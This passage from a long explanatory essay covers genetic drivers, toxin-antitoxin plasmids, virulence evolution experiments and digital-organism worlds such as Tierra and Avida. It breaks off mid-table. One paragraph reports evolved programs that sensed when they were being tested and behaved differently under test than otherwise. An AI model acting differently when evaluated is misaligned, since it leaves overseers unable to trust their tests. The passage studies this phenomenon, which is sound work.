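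The bias arises in the father's sperm. Several genes in the block make products that disturb a protein needed for swimming, and these products affect all his sperm. But sperm with the *t* also make a resistant version of that protein, which partly restores their swimming. The other sperm swim badly and rarely reach an egg.

Most pups with two *t* chromosomes die before birth. With some variants they survive, but the males are sterile. Suppose that 20 percent of adults of each sex carry one copy of a lethal variant, that mice mate at random, and that carrier males pass the *t* to 90 percent of the embryos they father.

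| | Without drive | With drive |
|---|---|---|
| Successful sperm with *t* | 10% | 18% |
| Eggs with *t* | 10% | 10% |
| Embryos with two copies, which die | 1% | 1.8% |
| Carriers among surviving pups | 18% | 25% |

The deaths would make the *t* rarer without drive, but with drive, carriers increase from 20 to 25 percent in one generation. If we repeat the calculation for later generations, carriers level off at two-thirds of the population, where the deaths cancel the advantage in sperm.

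Wild populations have far fewer carriers, between none and about 30 percent according to Presgraves and colleagues, so something else must keep the *t* rare. One candidate is females mating with several males. The *t* disables about half of a carrier male's sperm, which should put him at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links such mating to a fall in the number of carriers in a wild population.

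### Poison and antidote in yeast

Two strains of fission yeast have DNA that is 99.5 percent identical, yet their hybrids are almost sterile. In *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*, Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017) traced part of this sterility to a gene called *wtf4*.

The gene makes a short protein that poisons all four spores. It also makes a longer protein, an antidote that builds up only in the spores that inherit the gene. If only one parent had the gene, the two spores that inherit it receive both proteins and survive, while most of the spores without it die.

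Nuckolls and colleagues put *wtf4* into yeast that naturally lacks it. When only one chromosome of a pair carried the gene, it was in 96 percent of the surviving spores, but only 54 percent of spores survived, compared with 96 percent in controls. When both chromosomes carried it, survival was normal. An engineered version that made only the poison left 14 percent of spores alive. Another that made only the antidote killed no spores and protected its carriers from the complete gene.

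Deleting *wtf4* from both chromosomes didn't harm the yeast, so the gene doesn't seem to help its host's fertility. It becomes more common because spores without it die, not because it leaves extra copies of itself. *Wolbachia* spreads in a similar way when the embryos of uninfected females die.

Once a driver has spread to every member of a population, it has nothing left to kill, so selection no longer keeps its poison working. Presgraves and colleagues expect such drivers to decay unless they change. Yet *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* finds that *wtf* genes have lasted more than 100 million years, partly because they can move to new places in the genome, where some chromosomes lack them and they can drive again. In the fungus *Podospora*, two spore-killing genes sit inside a giant transposon, so they spread both by killing spores and by moving to new places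 in the genome.

### Plasmids that kill cells that lose them

Bacteria have a similar arrangement. Many plasmids carry a gene for a toxin and another for its antitoxin, which breaks down faster than the toxin does. As long as the plasmid is present, the cell keeps making both. If a daughter cell fails to inherit the plasmid, the antitoxin disappears first and the remaining toxin poisons the cell.

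Biologists had accepted this account since the 1980s without seeing it happen. Fraikin and Van Melderen filmed it in the bacterium *E. coli* for *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems* (2024). They followed about 30,000 divisions of cells carrying a plasmid with the toxin, and about as many of cells carrying a harmless version. Cells lost the first plasmid 31 times and the second 29 times, so the toxin doesn't prevent loss. It damages the DNA of cells that have already lost the plasmid. When the researchers forced a whole population to lose the toxin-carrying plasmid, the number of cells able to form colonies fell by 68 percent, and the survivors had repaired the damage.

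These cells depend on the plasmid, but they would have done fine if they had never carried it. They are an even clearer example of dependence without benefit than the amoebae.

*Beyond plasmid addiction* (Mendoza-Guido and Rojas-Jimenez, 2025) argues that competition between plasmids also explains why these toxin-antitoxin genes are common. If a second plasmid displaces the first, the first plasmid's toxin can kill the cell and the second plasmid with it. Some bacteria defend themselves with antitoxin genes on their own chromosomes, which neutralise the toxin from a plasmid so that the cell can lose the plasmid safely.

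### The parliament of genes

Chromosomal antitoxins are an example of a pattern that the biologist Egbert Leigh described in 1971. A selfish element harms the organism that carries it. Genes elsewhere in the genome share the harm but not the extra transmission, so any of them can gain by suppressing the element. Because these genes vastly outnumber those that benefit from the element, a suppressor is likely to arise eventually. Leigh compared this to a parliament in which the majority outvotes a small cabal.

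Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned his argument into a model. They consider a selfish gene that spreads by pushing some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, away from what is best for the organism. Its carriers with one copy pass it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of their offspring instead of half, but they have a fraction c fewer offspring. The gene spreads if

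c < t(1 − c)

If t is 0.5, the gene reaches three-quarters of a carrier's offspring and spreads as long as it reduces their number by less than a third. The same limit applies to the transposon that copied itself onto a second chromosome.

A suppressor also has a cost, s, such as the energy needed to silence the gene. Once the selfish gene is common, a suppressor on another chromosome spreads if

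s < c

Suppose that carrying the selfish gene reduces an organism's number of offspring by 20 percent and carrying the suppressor reduces it by 1 percent. While the suppressor is rare, its numbers grow by a factor of 0.99/0.80, or about 24 percent per generation. A selfish gene that does very little harm can escape suppression, but selection tends to favour stronger versions, which do more harm and so make suppression worthwhile.

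A new selfish gene still does damage until its suppressor arises. If new selfish genes and new suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over time is θ/(1 − θ) of its full strength, where θ is the share of the genome that gains from the distortion. Scott and West estimate that in women, about 4 percent of genes would gain from a bias towards daughters, so the average bias would be about 4 percent of its full strength. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces proportionally more selfish genes and suppressors.

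Fruit flies provide good evidence for suppression. In *D. simulans*, the gene *Dox* on the X chromosome stops sperm with a Y chromosome from maturing, so more than 80 percent of an affected male's offspring would be daughters. This rarely happens, because *Nmy*, a rearranged copy of *Dox* on another chromosome, silences *Dox* by RNA interference. As with piRNAs, the defence is built from the element it suppresses. The same is true of some *wtf* genes that have lost the poison but kept the antidote. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes one that protects spores by imitating another driver's antidote.

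Crosses between fly species can separate a driver from its suppressor. Scott and West point out that such crosses sometimes reveal skewed sex ratios that neither species shows alone. The plant genes that restore pollen also fit the pattern.

### When suppression fails

In the model, suppression might fail for any of three reasons: it does more harm than it prevents, no suitable mutation has occurred yet, or too large a share of the genome gains from the distortion.

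The last of these depends on how genes are linked. Genes close to a driver on the same chromosome are usually inherited with it, so they gain from its success. Paired chromosomes normally break up such groups by exchanging DNA. But several stretches of the *t* chromosome are reversed, which prevents this exchange with the normal chromosome and keeps the block together. Without the exchange, the block accumulates harmful mutations, as *Buchnera* does, and Presgraves and colleagues report the same for several other drivers.

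The *t*-haplotype is also the case that fits the parliament of genes least well. It is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old, and biologists have found no established suppressor. An old driver in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* also appears to have none. *Ancient gene drives* calls the long survival of such drivers a paradox, since theory predicts that they will either take over or disappear. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why some drivers quickly produce suppressors and others don't.

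Scott and West's model leaves out transposons and drivers like the *t*, which can spread without changing a trait of the organism, so it supports Leigh most strongly for genes such as sex-ratio distorters. The known examples are also a biased sample, because an active driver that skews the sex ratio is easy to notice, while a suppressed one may show up only in a cross with another population. Suppression is probably more common than the list of known drivers suggests, but nobody yet knows how often it fails.

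### Selfish elements put to use

Some silencing systems use proteins that recognise particular transposons. Humans have hundreds of genes for one such family, the KRAB zinc-finger proteins, many of which bind to transposon DNA and shut it down. One of them, ZNF93, silenced a group of transposons called L1 in our primate ancestors. L1 then spread again through elements that had lost the 129 DNA letters where ZNF93 binds. Almeida, Blumer and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic co-evolution of transposable elements and the piRNA pathway*, describe transposons and piRNA defences evolving together in African cichlid fishes.

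Hosts have also taken over parts of transposons for their own use. Developing immune cells build antibody genes by cutting out stretches of DNA and joining the remaining segments in many combinations, which lets the body recognise a huge variety of germs. The enzyme that makes the cuts, RAG, descends from the enzyme of a cut-and-paste transposon. Lancelets, small fish-like relatives of vertebrates, still have a related transposon that carries versions of both RAG genes. The vertebrate RAG genes have lost the DNA ends that the enzyme recognises, so it can't move them to new places and they no longer replicate independently of the host.

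The benefit is less obvious for the spliceosome, the machinery that cuts non-coding stretches called introns out of RNA before the cell makes a protein. Its core closely resembles group II introns, mobile elements in bacteria that can cut themselves out of RNA and insert copies into DNA. Biologists think both introns and the spliceosome descend from such elements, which may have arrived with the ancestor of mitochondria. Today's cells use splicing to make several proteins from one gene, but even if they didn't, they would die without it because their genes are full of introns.

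*Paramecium* shows how host control can lead to this kind of dependence. It keeps one nucleus for reproduction and builds another for everyday use. While building the second, it uses an enzyme that came from a transposon to cut out tens of thousands of inserted stretches of DNA, many also descended from transposons. Because the cell removes them so precisely, insertions that would otherwise break a gene do little harm. *Massive colonization of protein-coding exons by selfish genetic elements* (Sellis, Guérin and colleagues, 2021) documents how many of these insertions lie inside protein-coding genes in the reproductive nucleus. The cell can no longer make working versions of those genes without the enzyme that removes the insertions.

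## Experiments that changed how parasites spread

Biologists can watch fast-breeding parasites evolve, whereas they had to work out the history of most of the partnerships described so far from living descendants and old specimens. In these experiments, they start every line from the same ancestor, change how the parasite reaches new hosts, and measure its descendants' virulence, meaning the harm they do to their hosts. Many of the experiments test the trade-off theory of virulence.

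Biologists once expected parasites to evolve to become harmless, since a parasite that kills its host loses its habitat. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* reports that researchers challenged this view in the mid-20th century, when they began to consider competition among strains. A harmful strain can replace a milder one if it infects more new hosts before its host dies or recovers.

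### How harm can pay

Epidemiologists measure a parasite's success by R0, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when everyone else is still susceptible:

R0 = T / (d + v + r)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Transmission: new infections that one infected host causes per day |
| d | The host's ordinary death rate |
| v | Harm: the extra death rate that the parasite causes |
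| r | The rate at which infected hosts recover |

*The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains the formula as the speed of transmission multiplied by the length of the infection. If d, v and r add up to 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average.

Roy Anderson, Robert May and Paul Ewald developed the trade-off theory in the early 1980s. According to the theory, no parasite can have the ideal combination of a high T and a v of zero, because faster copying makes the host both more infectious and sicker.

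The outcome depends on how transmission and harm are related. In this invented example, d and r together are 0.1 per day:

| Strain | Harm (v) | R0 if harm and transmission are unrelated | R0 if transmission rises with harm but levels off | R0 if transmission rises in proportion to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.02 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

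When transmission levels off, the mild, intermediate and severe strains cause 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83 new infections per day. The severe strain spreads fastest, but its infections last 1.7 days on average, compared with 5 days for the intermediate strain. The old expectation that parasites evolve to become harmless is correct only if harm and transmission are unrelated.

Selection therefore favors intermediate harm only if transmission levels off as harm increases. In *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, Ebert and Bull (2003) complain that researchers have rarely checked whether it does.

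One of the better tests used water fleas and a bacterium that releases its spores only when the flea dies, so the researchers could count all the spores an infection produced. Ebert and Bull (2008) report that spore production was highest when the flea died after an intermediate time. Some bacteria killed their hosts before making any spores.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known case began in 1950, when Australia released myxoma virus to control European rabbits. The virus causes a mild skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but the released strain killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the European rabbits it infected. Mosquitoes carry the virus on their mouthparts from one rabbit's sores to the next.

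Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected viruses from the wild over the following decades and tested them on laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved alongside the virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains became dominant within two years, even though people kept releasing more lethal ones. The milder strains still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, but the rabbits lived longer, so mosquitoes had more time to bite them. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* gives a death rate of 60 to 95 percent for the strains that came to dominate.

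Rabbits recovered quickly from the mildest strains, so the myxoma virus didn't become harmless. In the formula, a lower v came with a higher r. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that researchers first described the trade-off in these terms, and only later found evidence that harm also affected the rate of transmission.

The rabbits were evolving too. When researchers infected wild rabbits with the same weakened strain after each yearly outbreak, fewer died each time, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. The virus then became more dangerous again. Viruses collected in the 1990s caused a lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, and some killed them faster than the 1950 strain had. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways* interprets this as a response to the rabbits' resistance,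 because a virus that resistant rabbits can fight off quickly has to suppress their immune systems more strongly to keep spreading.

Ebert and Bull doubt that the early decline generalizes much to ordinary diseases. People had picked an extremely lethal virus and put it into a species it had not evolved in, so its harm had a lot of room to fall. The decline doesn't show whether selection adjusts harm as readily within its normal range. The release also had no control group, and the virus and its host evolved at the same time.

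### Parasites carried by the experimenter

In serial passage experiments, researchers move a parasite from host to host themselves, often by injecting infected blood. The parasite no longer has to keep its host alive or leave it unaided, so only selection within hosts remains. Harm to the host usually rises within weeks or months because the fastest-growing variants take over. Ebert and Bull's 2008 chapter cites a malaria experiment in which harm rose even though the researchers were selecting for less harmful parasites.

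These results show what selection among hosts normally prevents, but they only partly fit the trade-off theory. The theory says that harm and transmission rise together, so the more harmful parasites should also have been better at spreading naturally, but they were often worse.

Vaccine makers have long used a related effect. A parasite that adapts to growing in laboratory cultures often grows badly in people, and can then immunise them without making them ill. Selection can reverse this weakening when the parasite spreads between people again. The oral polio vaccine has caused several local outbreaks in this way.

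### Phages that live or die with their hosts

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many kill the cell, but f1 and its close relative M13 leave it alive. The infected cell releases new phages (horizontal transmission) and passes the infection to its daughter cells (vertical transmission), so experimenters can block the first route and keep the second.

Vertical transmission adds a term to the formula. If an infected host produces infected offspring at rate b, then

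R0 = (T + b) / (d + v + r)

Suppose a gentle phage has a b of 1.0 and a T of 0.2, a harsh one has a b of 0.7 and a T of 0.8, and their hosts die equally often. The formula's numerator is then 1.2 for the gentle phage and 1.5 for the harsh one, so the harsh one spreads faster. If there are half as many uninfected cells to infect, T halves and both numerators are 1.1, so the two spread equally fast. If there are no uninfected cells, T is zero and the gentle phage spreads faster, with a numerator of 1.0 compared with 0.7.

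James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested the two extremes of transmission with the phage f1 in 1991. The variants that slowed their hosts least took over when the phage could pass only from a cell to its daughters, but they lost their advantage when it could also infect new cells.

Related experiments used M13 carrying a gene that made its host resistant to an antibiotic. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) recount in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* that these phages stopped producing infectious particles under vertical transmission, when horizontal transmission no longer brought them any copies. Some lost part of their DNA and persisted much as plasmids do, and others inserted themselves into the bacterial chromosome.

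Sharon Messenger, Molineux and Bull tried a less extreme comparison in 1999. All their f1 lines alternated between periods of vertical transmission and periods when they had to infect new cells, but the vertical periods were eight times longer in one treatment than in the other. The phages with shorter vertical periods, which had to infect new cells more often, evolved to do more harm and produce more phages, as the theory predicts. In their 2003 paper, Ebert and Bull call the response small for the amount of selection. Messenger's team could also see it only after correcting for large differences between rounds of measurement.

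Phage lambda allows a different test because it can lie dormant in the bacterial chromosome, where the cell copies it. One mutant of lambda is much more likely to kill the cell and spread to others. In *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013) put ordinary lambda and the mutant into cultures of *E. coli* and followed the epidemic. The mutant's share of the phage population rose early, while most cells were uninfected, then fell as uninfected cells ran out.

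The arrangement of hosts also affects which parasites spread. Cells with dormant lambda are immune to the mutant, so a cluster of them blocks its spread. In *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* (2015), the dormant phage outcompeted the mutant when bacteria stayed near their relatives, but lost when the experimenters mixed them. Mixing also favoured exploitation in the model of Lynch and colleagues.

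*Modeling endosymbioses* reviews a model in which a very helpful symbiont ends its own horizontal transmission. Hosts with the symbiont outcompete those without it until no uninfected hosts remain. The symbionts then stay with their hosts longer and evolve to limit their own numbers. In the model, this happens only if both partners benefit a lot.

### A barley virus and a jellyfish's algae

Stewart, Logsdon and Kelley (2005), in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of Virulence*, used a virus that spreads between barley plants (horizontally) and through their seeds (vertically). They first transmitted it only horizontally, then only vertically.

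| Stage | Change in transmission | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Four generations of horizontal transmission | Horizontal infectivity nearly doubled | Nearly tripled |
| Three further generations of vertical transmission | Vertical transmission rose by 16 percent | Fell by 40 percent |

The harm quickly rose to nearly triple its starting level, then quickly fell by 40 percent, which still left it well above where it started. Viruses that had adapted to one route of transmission also became worse at spreading by the other.

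The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but apparently not its cause. According to the theory, faster copying causes both the harm and the transmission, but Stewart and colleagues found no link between the harm and the concentration of virus in the plant. Some other property of the virus must have changed.

In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) passed three strains of cucumber mosaic virus through thale cress, either vertically, from parent to offspring, or horizontally, from plant to plant. Vertical transmission again reduced the harm, and it also selected for more resistant plants. An infection can therefore become milder because the host has changed, so such experiments need to test evolved parasites on the original hosts.

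Upside-down jellyfish need algae that they take up from seawater. Like the rhizobia of legumes, the algae help their hosts even though hosts don't inherit them from their parents. To find out why, Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox, in work published in 2006, forced some algae to pass between unrelated jellyfish and others to pass from parent to offspring. According to the summary in *Symbiont location, host fitness, and possible coadaptation in a symbiosis* (Shu, Brock and colleagues, 2018), the first group became more parasitic and the second more mutualistic.

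This makes the cooperation of wild algae harder to explain, since they spread in the way that led to parasitism in the laboratory. The project's grant abstract on Grantome suggests that repeated contact between the same partners may favour cooperative algae, or that the jellyfish may reward good algae and punish bad ones. The laboratory result is compatible with host control in the wild, because an experimenter who moves the algae by hand bypasses part of any choice the jellyfish would make.

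### Results that contradict the theory

Shapiro and colleagues expected horizontal transmission to make the phage M13 more harmful. Under their conditions, the phage was helpful from the start, because infected *E. coli* grew faster than uninfected bacteria. The researchers grew 18 populations in each of four treatments for 20 rounds. The treatments differed in how many of the bacteria at the start of each round were fresh and uninfected.

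| Fresh bacteria at each round | What happened to the phage |
|---|---|
| None | Disappeared from 15 of the 18 populations |
| About 1% | Persisted; infected bacteria evolved the fastest growth |
| About 50% | Persisted |
| 100% | Persisted; no significant change in its effect on the original bacteria |

The purely horizontal phages had not become more harmful, but the phages from the other three treatments had become more harmful to the original bacteria, which reached lower densities with them than without any phage. Yet the bacteria that had evolved with these phages grew faster than bacteria that had evolved without any. They had probably evolved to tolerate a phage that was becoming more dangerous to other bacteria. A parasite can therefore look harmless in its usual host and still cause disease in a new one.

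It is hard to say how much of this was due to transmission. In the purely horizontal treatment, the researchers replaced the bacteria every round, so only the phage could evolve, whereas both partners could evolve in the other treatments. A reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* called the results "difficult to interpret", and Shapiro and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of transmission from that of bacterial evolution.

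A simpler explanation for the lost phages is that a dividing cell doesn't share out its copies of M13 evenly, so some daughter cells receive none. In the researchers' simulations, a helpful phage could vanish even when cells retained it more than 90 percent of the time. As with *Wolbachia*, the infection has to benefit its host enough to make up for the offspring that don't inherit it. A little horizontal transmission kept M13 in the population.

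Other predictions have been no more accurate. In theory, parasites should do more harm when their hosts have short lives, because they lose less by killing a host that would soon die anyway. An experiment with water fleas did not confirm this. In another experiment, phage T7, a virus that bursts the bacteria it infects to get out, evolved to kill at close to the predicted speed when bacteria were plentiful. When bacteria were scarce, it waited much less time than predicted before bursting them.

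The theory also assumes that a host's death limits the parasite's spread. HIV seems to spread mostly in the first months of an infection, years before an untreated patient dies. Polio does its damage in the nervous system, but it doesn't spread from there. *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* states that for the vast majority of human viruses, almost nothing is known about what limits transmission. If harming the host has little effect on a parasite's spread, selection does little to reduce that harm.

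Ebert and Bull conclude that the evidence is much stronger for vertical transmission than for the horizontal trade-off, where harming the host hurts the parasite only indirectly and many other things affect how well it spreads.

They recommend selecting against the harm itself, and their main example is diphtheria. Some diphtheria bacteria make a toxin that inflames the throat, which presumably helps them grow and spread. The vaccine makes people immune to the toxin but not to the bacterium. In a vaccinated person, the toxin no longer helps the bacteria, but harmless strains without it can still live in the throat. Toxic strains became rarer where vaccination was widespread and returned in the former Soviet Union when vaccination lapsed.

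### Partnerships made in the laboratory

In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon noticed that bacteria had infected his amoebae, with tens of thousands in each cell. The survivors grew well within a few years, and they came to need the bacteria. To find out what had changed, Jeon exchanged nuclei between infected and uninfected amoebae. Nuclei from the infected line no longer worked normally in cells without the bacteria, so the dependence lay at least partly in the host's nucleus.

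Ebert and Bull list these amoebae among the cases in which vertical transmission reduced harm.

Jeon still had uninfected amoebae of the original strain for comparison, but Shu and colleagues had no original strain for the wild social amoebae they studied, about a third of which carry *Burkholderia* bacteria. They used antibiotics to cure amoebae from 12 wild lines, then infected them again. The bacteria reduced the number of healthy spores in every group, but one species did less damage to amoebae whose ancestors had carried it. Shu and colleagues infer that those hosts had evolved tolerance. The bacteria may instead have lasted only in lines that tolerated them from the start, which a comparison of wild lines can't easily rule out.

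Dependence can also evolve between two parasites. Sachs and Bull made f1 share its hosts with another phage, IKe, under conditions where neither could survive in a cell without the other. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* reports that after 50 rounds f1 was making 50 times as many copies of itself as at the start, and IKe 1,000 times as many. The two genomes often travelled in a single protein shell. By about round 20, IKe could no longer make its own shell and was using f1's.

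In 2024, Giger and colleagues created a partnership by injecting bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus*. The first attempt, with *E. coli*, failed because the fungus built internal walls that sealed the bacteria off. A second bacterium, *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which naturally lives inside other strains of this fungus, got into a small share of the spores.

Carrying the bacteria harmed the fungus at first, and few of the infected spores grew. The researchers picked out spores that contained bacteria, grew them, and repeated this over several generations. The infected fungus recovered much of its lost fitness and accumulated mutations. Inside the fungus, the bacteria also made a toxin that the fungus could not make alone.

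Computer models suggest that most new partnerships begin at a disadvantage to hosts without a symbiont. *Modeling endosymbioses* paired bacteria at random, one inside the other, and calculated whether their chemistry would let both grow. More than half of the pairs were viable, but very few grew faster than the bacteria did on their own. In the fungus experiment, the partnership survived this early disadvantage because people chose which spores to grow. Jeon did not select his amoebae for carrying bacteria, but the amoebae apparently had no way to get rid of the bacteria.

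## Digital organisms that evolved parasites

Some artificial worlds of self-copying computer programs have produced parasites, even though the programs have no biochemistry and many are only a few dozen instructions long. Researchers write the rules of these worlds and can often trace each program back to its ancestor, whereas biologists who study phages or amoebae have to accept the chemistry that links them to their partners.

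### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments of this kind in 1953, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His organisms were whole numbers in a row of up to 512 cells. In each generation, a number copies itself as many cells to the right as its value, or to the left if it is negative. If the cell it reaches already holds another number, it copies itself again from its original cell, by the distance and direction that other number gives. For example, a 4 in cell 10 copies itself into cell 14, and if cell 14 holds a −3, it also copies itself into cell 7. A number can therefore gain copies by having suitable neighbours.

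Barricelli reported groups of numbers that reproduced as a unit. He also reported parasites, patterns that could multiply only in the presence of a host pattern, which sometimes survived and sometimes died. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, reran his rules in rows of 256 cells for 512 generations, and self-repeating patterns spread as he had described. They did not look for parasites, so the evidence for those is still Barricelli's own description, and they point out that he lacked the computing power to test such properties rigorously.

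Barricelli found that when the same rules applied everywhere, one simple pattern took over and evolution stopped. He reported that evolution continued longer if different parts of the row had different rules, or if separate worlds exchanged segments.

Ashford and colleagues also tried DNA-like rules that Barricelli had only sketched, running each version 50 times. Repeated stretches of six to eight letters became common in many runs when strands could pair with matching strands and then split, but rarely when strands could only grow at one end.

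### The Tierra ancestor

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Thomas Ray, a biologist, put one program into it. This ancestor was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to find its length.
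2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying procedure, which fills the block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, and the copy starts running as a separate program.

When about 375 programs had filled the memory to 80 percent, Tierra began deleting programs to make room. It kept them in a queue, with the newest at the bottom, and always deleted the one at the top. A program moved up when one of its instructions failed, so Tierra tended to delete old and faulty programs first.

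Tierra also caused mutations by flipping about one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions that programs ran, and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copied.

### Parasites and their hosts

A program in Tierra could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run the code of any other program, which made parasitism possible. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marked the copying procedure and 1110 marked the end of the program. Flipping a single bit turned the first into the second. A program with this mutation stopped measuring itself too early, calculated its length as 45 instructions, and left the copying procedure out of its offspring.

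When one of these short offspring tries to run the missing procedure, Tierra searches nearby memory for the matching pattern. If another program is within a few hundred instructions, the short one runs that program's copying procedure. This parasite uses its own processor time, so it harms its host only by competing with it. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop.

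Parasites evolved in Tierra through one copying error and access to another program's code. Nobody had written a parasite, and nothing in the programs represented a goal or another program's interests, so parasitism does not require biochemistry or intent.

More types followed:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself without help |
| First parasite | 45 | Runs a nearby program's copying procedure |
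| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself; the first parasite dies out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Persists beside the resistant host |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself and makes parasites copy it too |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only beside similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes over their copying |

Ray does not explain how the hosts resisted parasites or how the later parasite got around their resistance. He tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade the resistant hosts.

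The hyperparasite differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite ran the hyperparasite's copying procedure, the procedure kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite made copies of the hyperparasite.

Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. As in Frank's model, high relatedness favoured cooperation, and the social programs appeared. Each relied on a similar neighbour to pass control back to it during copying. The cheats then evolved to intercept that control.

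Ray studied these relationships in detail only in worlds that favoured short programs. A parasite with 45 instructions had an advantage there only while hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, parasites could no longer find a copying procedure, so their instructions failed and Tierra deleted them sooner. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Parasites also kept more kinds of host alive. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 different lengths and turned mutation off. Only the eight shortest kinds remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

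Ray also divided the ancestor's functions by hand between two programs, one of 46 instructions and one of 64. Neither could copy itself alone, but both multiplied when he put them together. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved in Tierra on their own.

### How parasites made hosts more complex

In Avida, a later system, free-living programs cannot evolve into parasites, nor parasites into free-living programs, according to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*. Experiments with Avida therefore show what parasites do to their hosts, but not how parasitism begins.

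*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which digital hosts had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to obtain the resources for copying themselves. The simplest functions need one basic operation and the hardest, EQUALS, needs five, but harder functions earned no more resources. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time.

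Fifty populations started with parasites and 50 without. All the first hosts could perform only one of the simplest functions. After roughly 8,000 generations, measured at the first hosts' reproduction speed, the EQUALS function had evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others.

A host can escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites lack. Individual parasites evolved to perform four or five functions, keeping simple ones as they gained new ones, so hosts needed increasingly complex functions to escape. If parasites had lost their old functions, hosts could have kept switching among a few simple ones. Most hosts performed only one function, because each extra one exposed them to more parasites.

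Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which parasites the hosts faced:

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| None | Low |
| One selected mutant at a time, matched with one selected host | No higher than without parasites |
| A varied population that could not evolve | Higher than without parasites |
| A replay of parasites from an earlier run | Higher than without parasites |
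| Parasites that evolved in response to the hosts | Highest |

The replay is a weaker test than it looks. Hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 runs, compared with 12 of the 50 runs in which the parasites could respond. Some hosts in the replay may have stayed simpler because they no longer had any parasites to escape.

The harder functions that made hosts more complex brought no extra resources and may have slowed copying, so their advantage lay in avoiding infection. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that had never had any.

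### Copying that crowds out useful work

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written program that copies itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) begins with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each. The system joins two programs end to end and runs the combined code. A program reproduces only if that code happens to copy it over its partner.

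Each program also had to calculate the value of a formula. Programs that succeeded were paired more often than those that failed, which were paired in only 30 percent of rounds.

The first programs to copy themselves used almost all of their 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for the task. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later, programs that could copy themselves with only a few bytes took over, and the number of solved tasks rose again. These programs would have taken over even without the tasks, because mutations broke them less often, but rewarding correct answers sped up the takeover.

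Cicala and colleagues also tried a version in which the system copied the programs, and the programs solved more of the harder tasks. This version comes closest to subordination, since the system controlled when a program multiplied and favoured those that did useful work. But programs also no longer needed copying code, which freed all 32 bytes for the task, and the system's copies were exact. The improvement therefore does not show that control over copying is enough by itself.

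Programs that passed the test were less likely to be paired if they took many steps to answer. As a side effect, in a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early during the test but kept running when paired with another program. They distinguished the two situations using a memory location that held the test's input and was always zero during pairing. They still gave the right answers, and this behaviour was more common when the penalty for extra steps was larger. Selection can therefore produce programs that behave differently under test, even when they are far too simple to know they are being tested.

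### Programs that stopped taking energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) added energy to a similar world of 16,384 random programs. Every program receives 24 units of energy per round, and each instruction uses one unit. Two paired programs run at the same time, and the one with more energy gets more turns. An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of that energy is lost.

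Suppose that copying takes 11 instructions and that a program uses STEAL once, to take 16 units. Its energy changes over the round as follows:

| | Partner does not use STEAL | Partner uses STEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not use STEAL | +13 | −3 |
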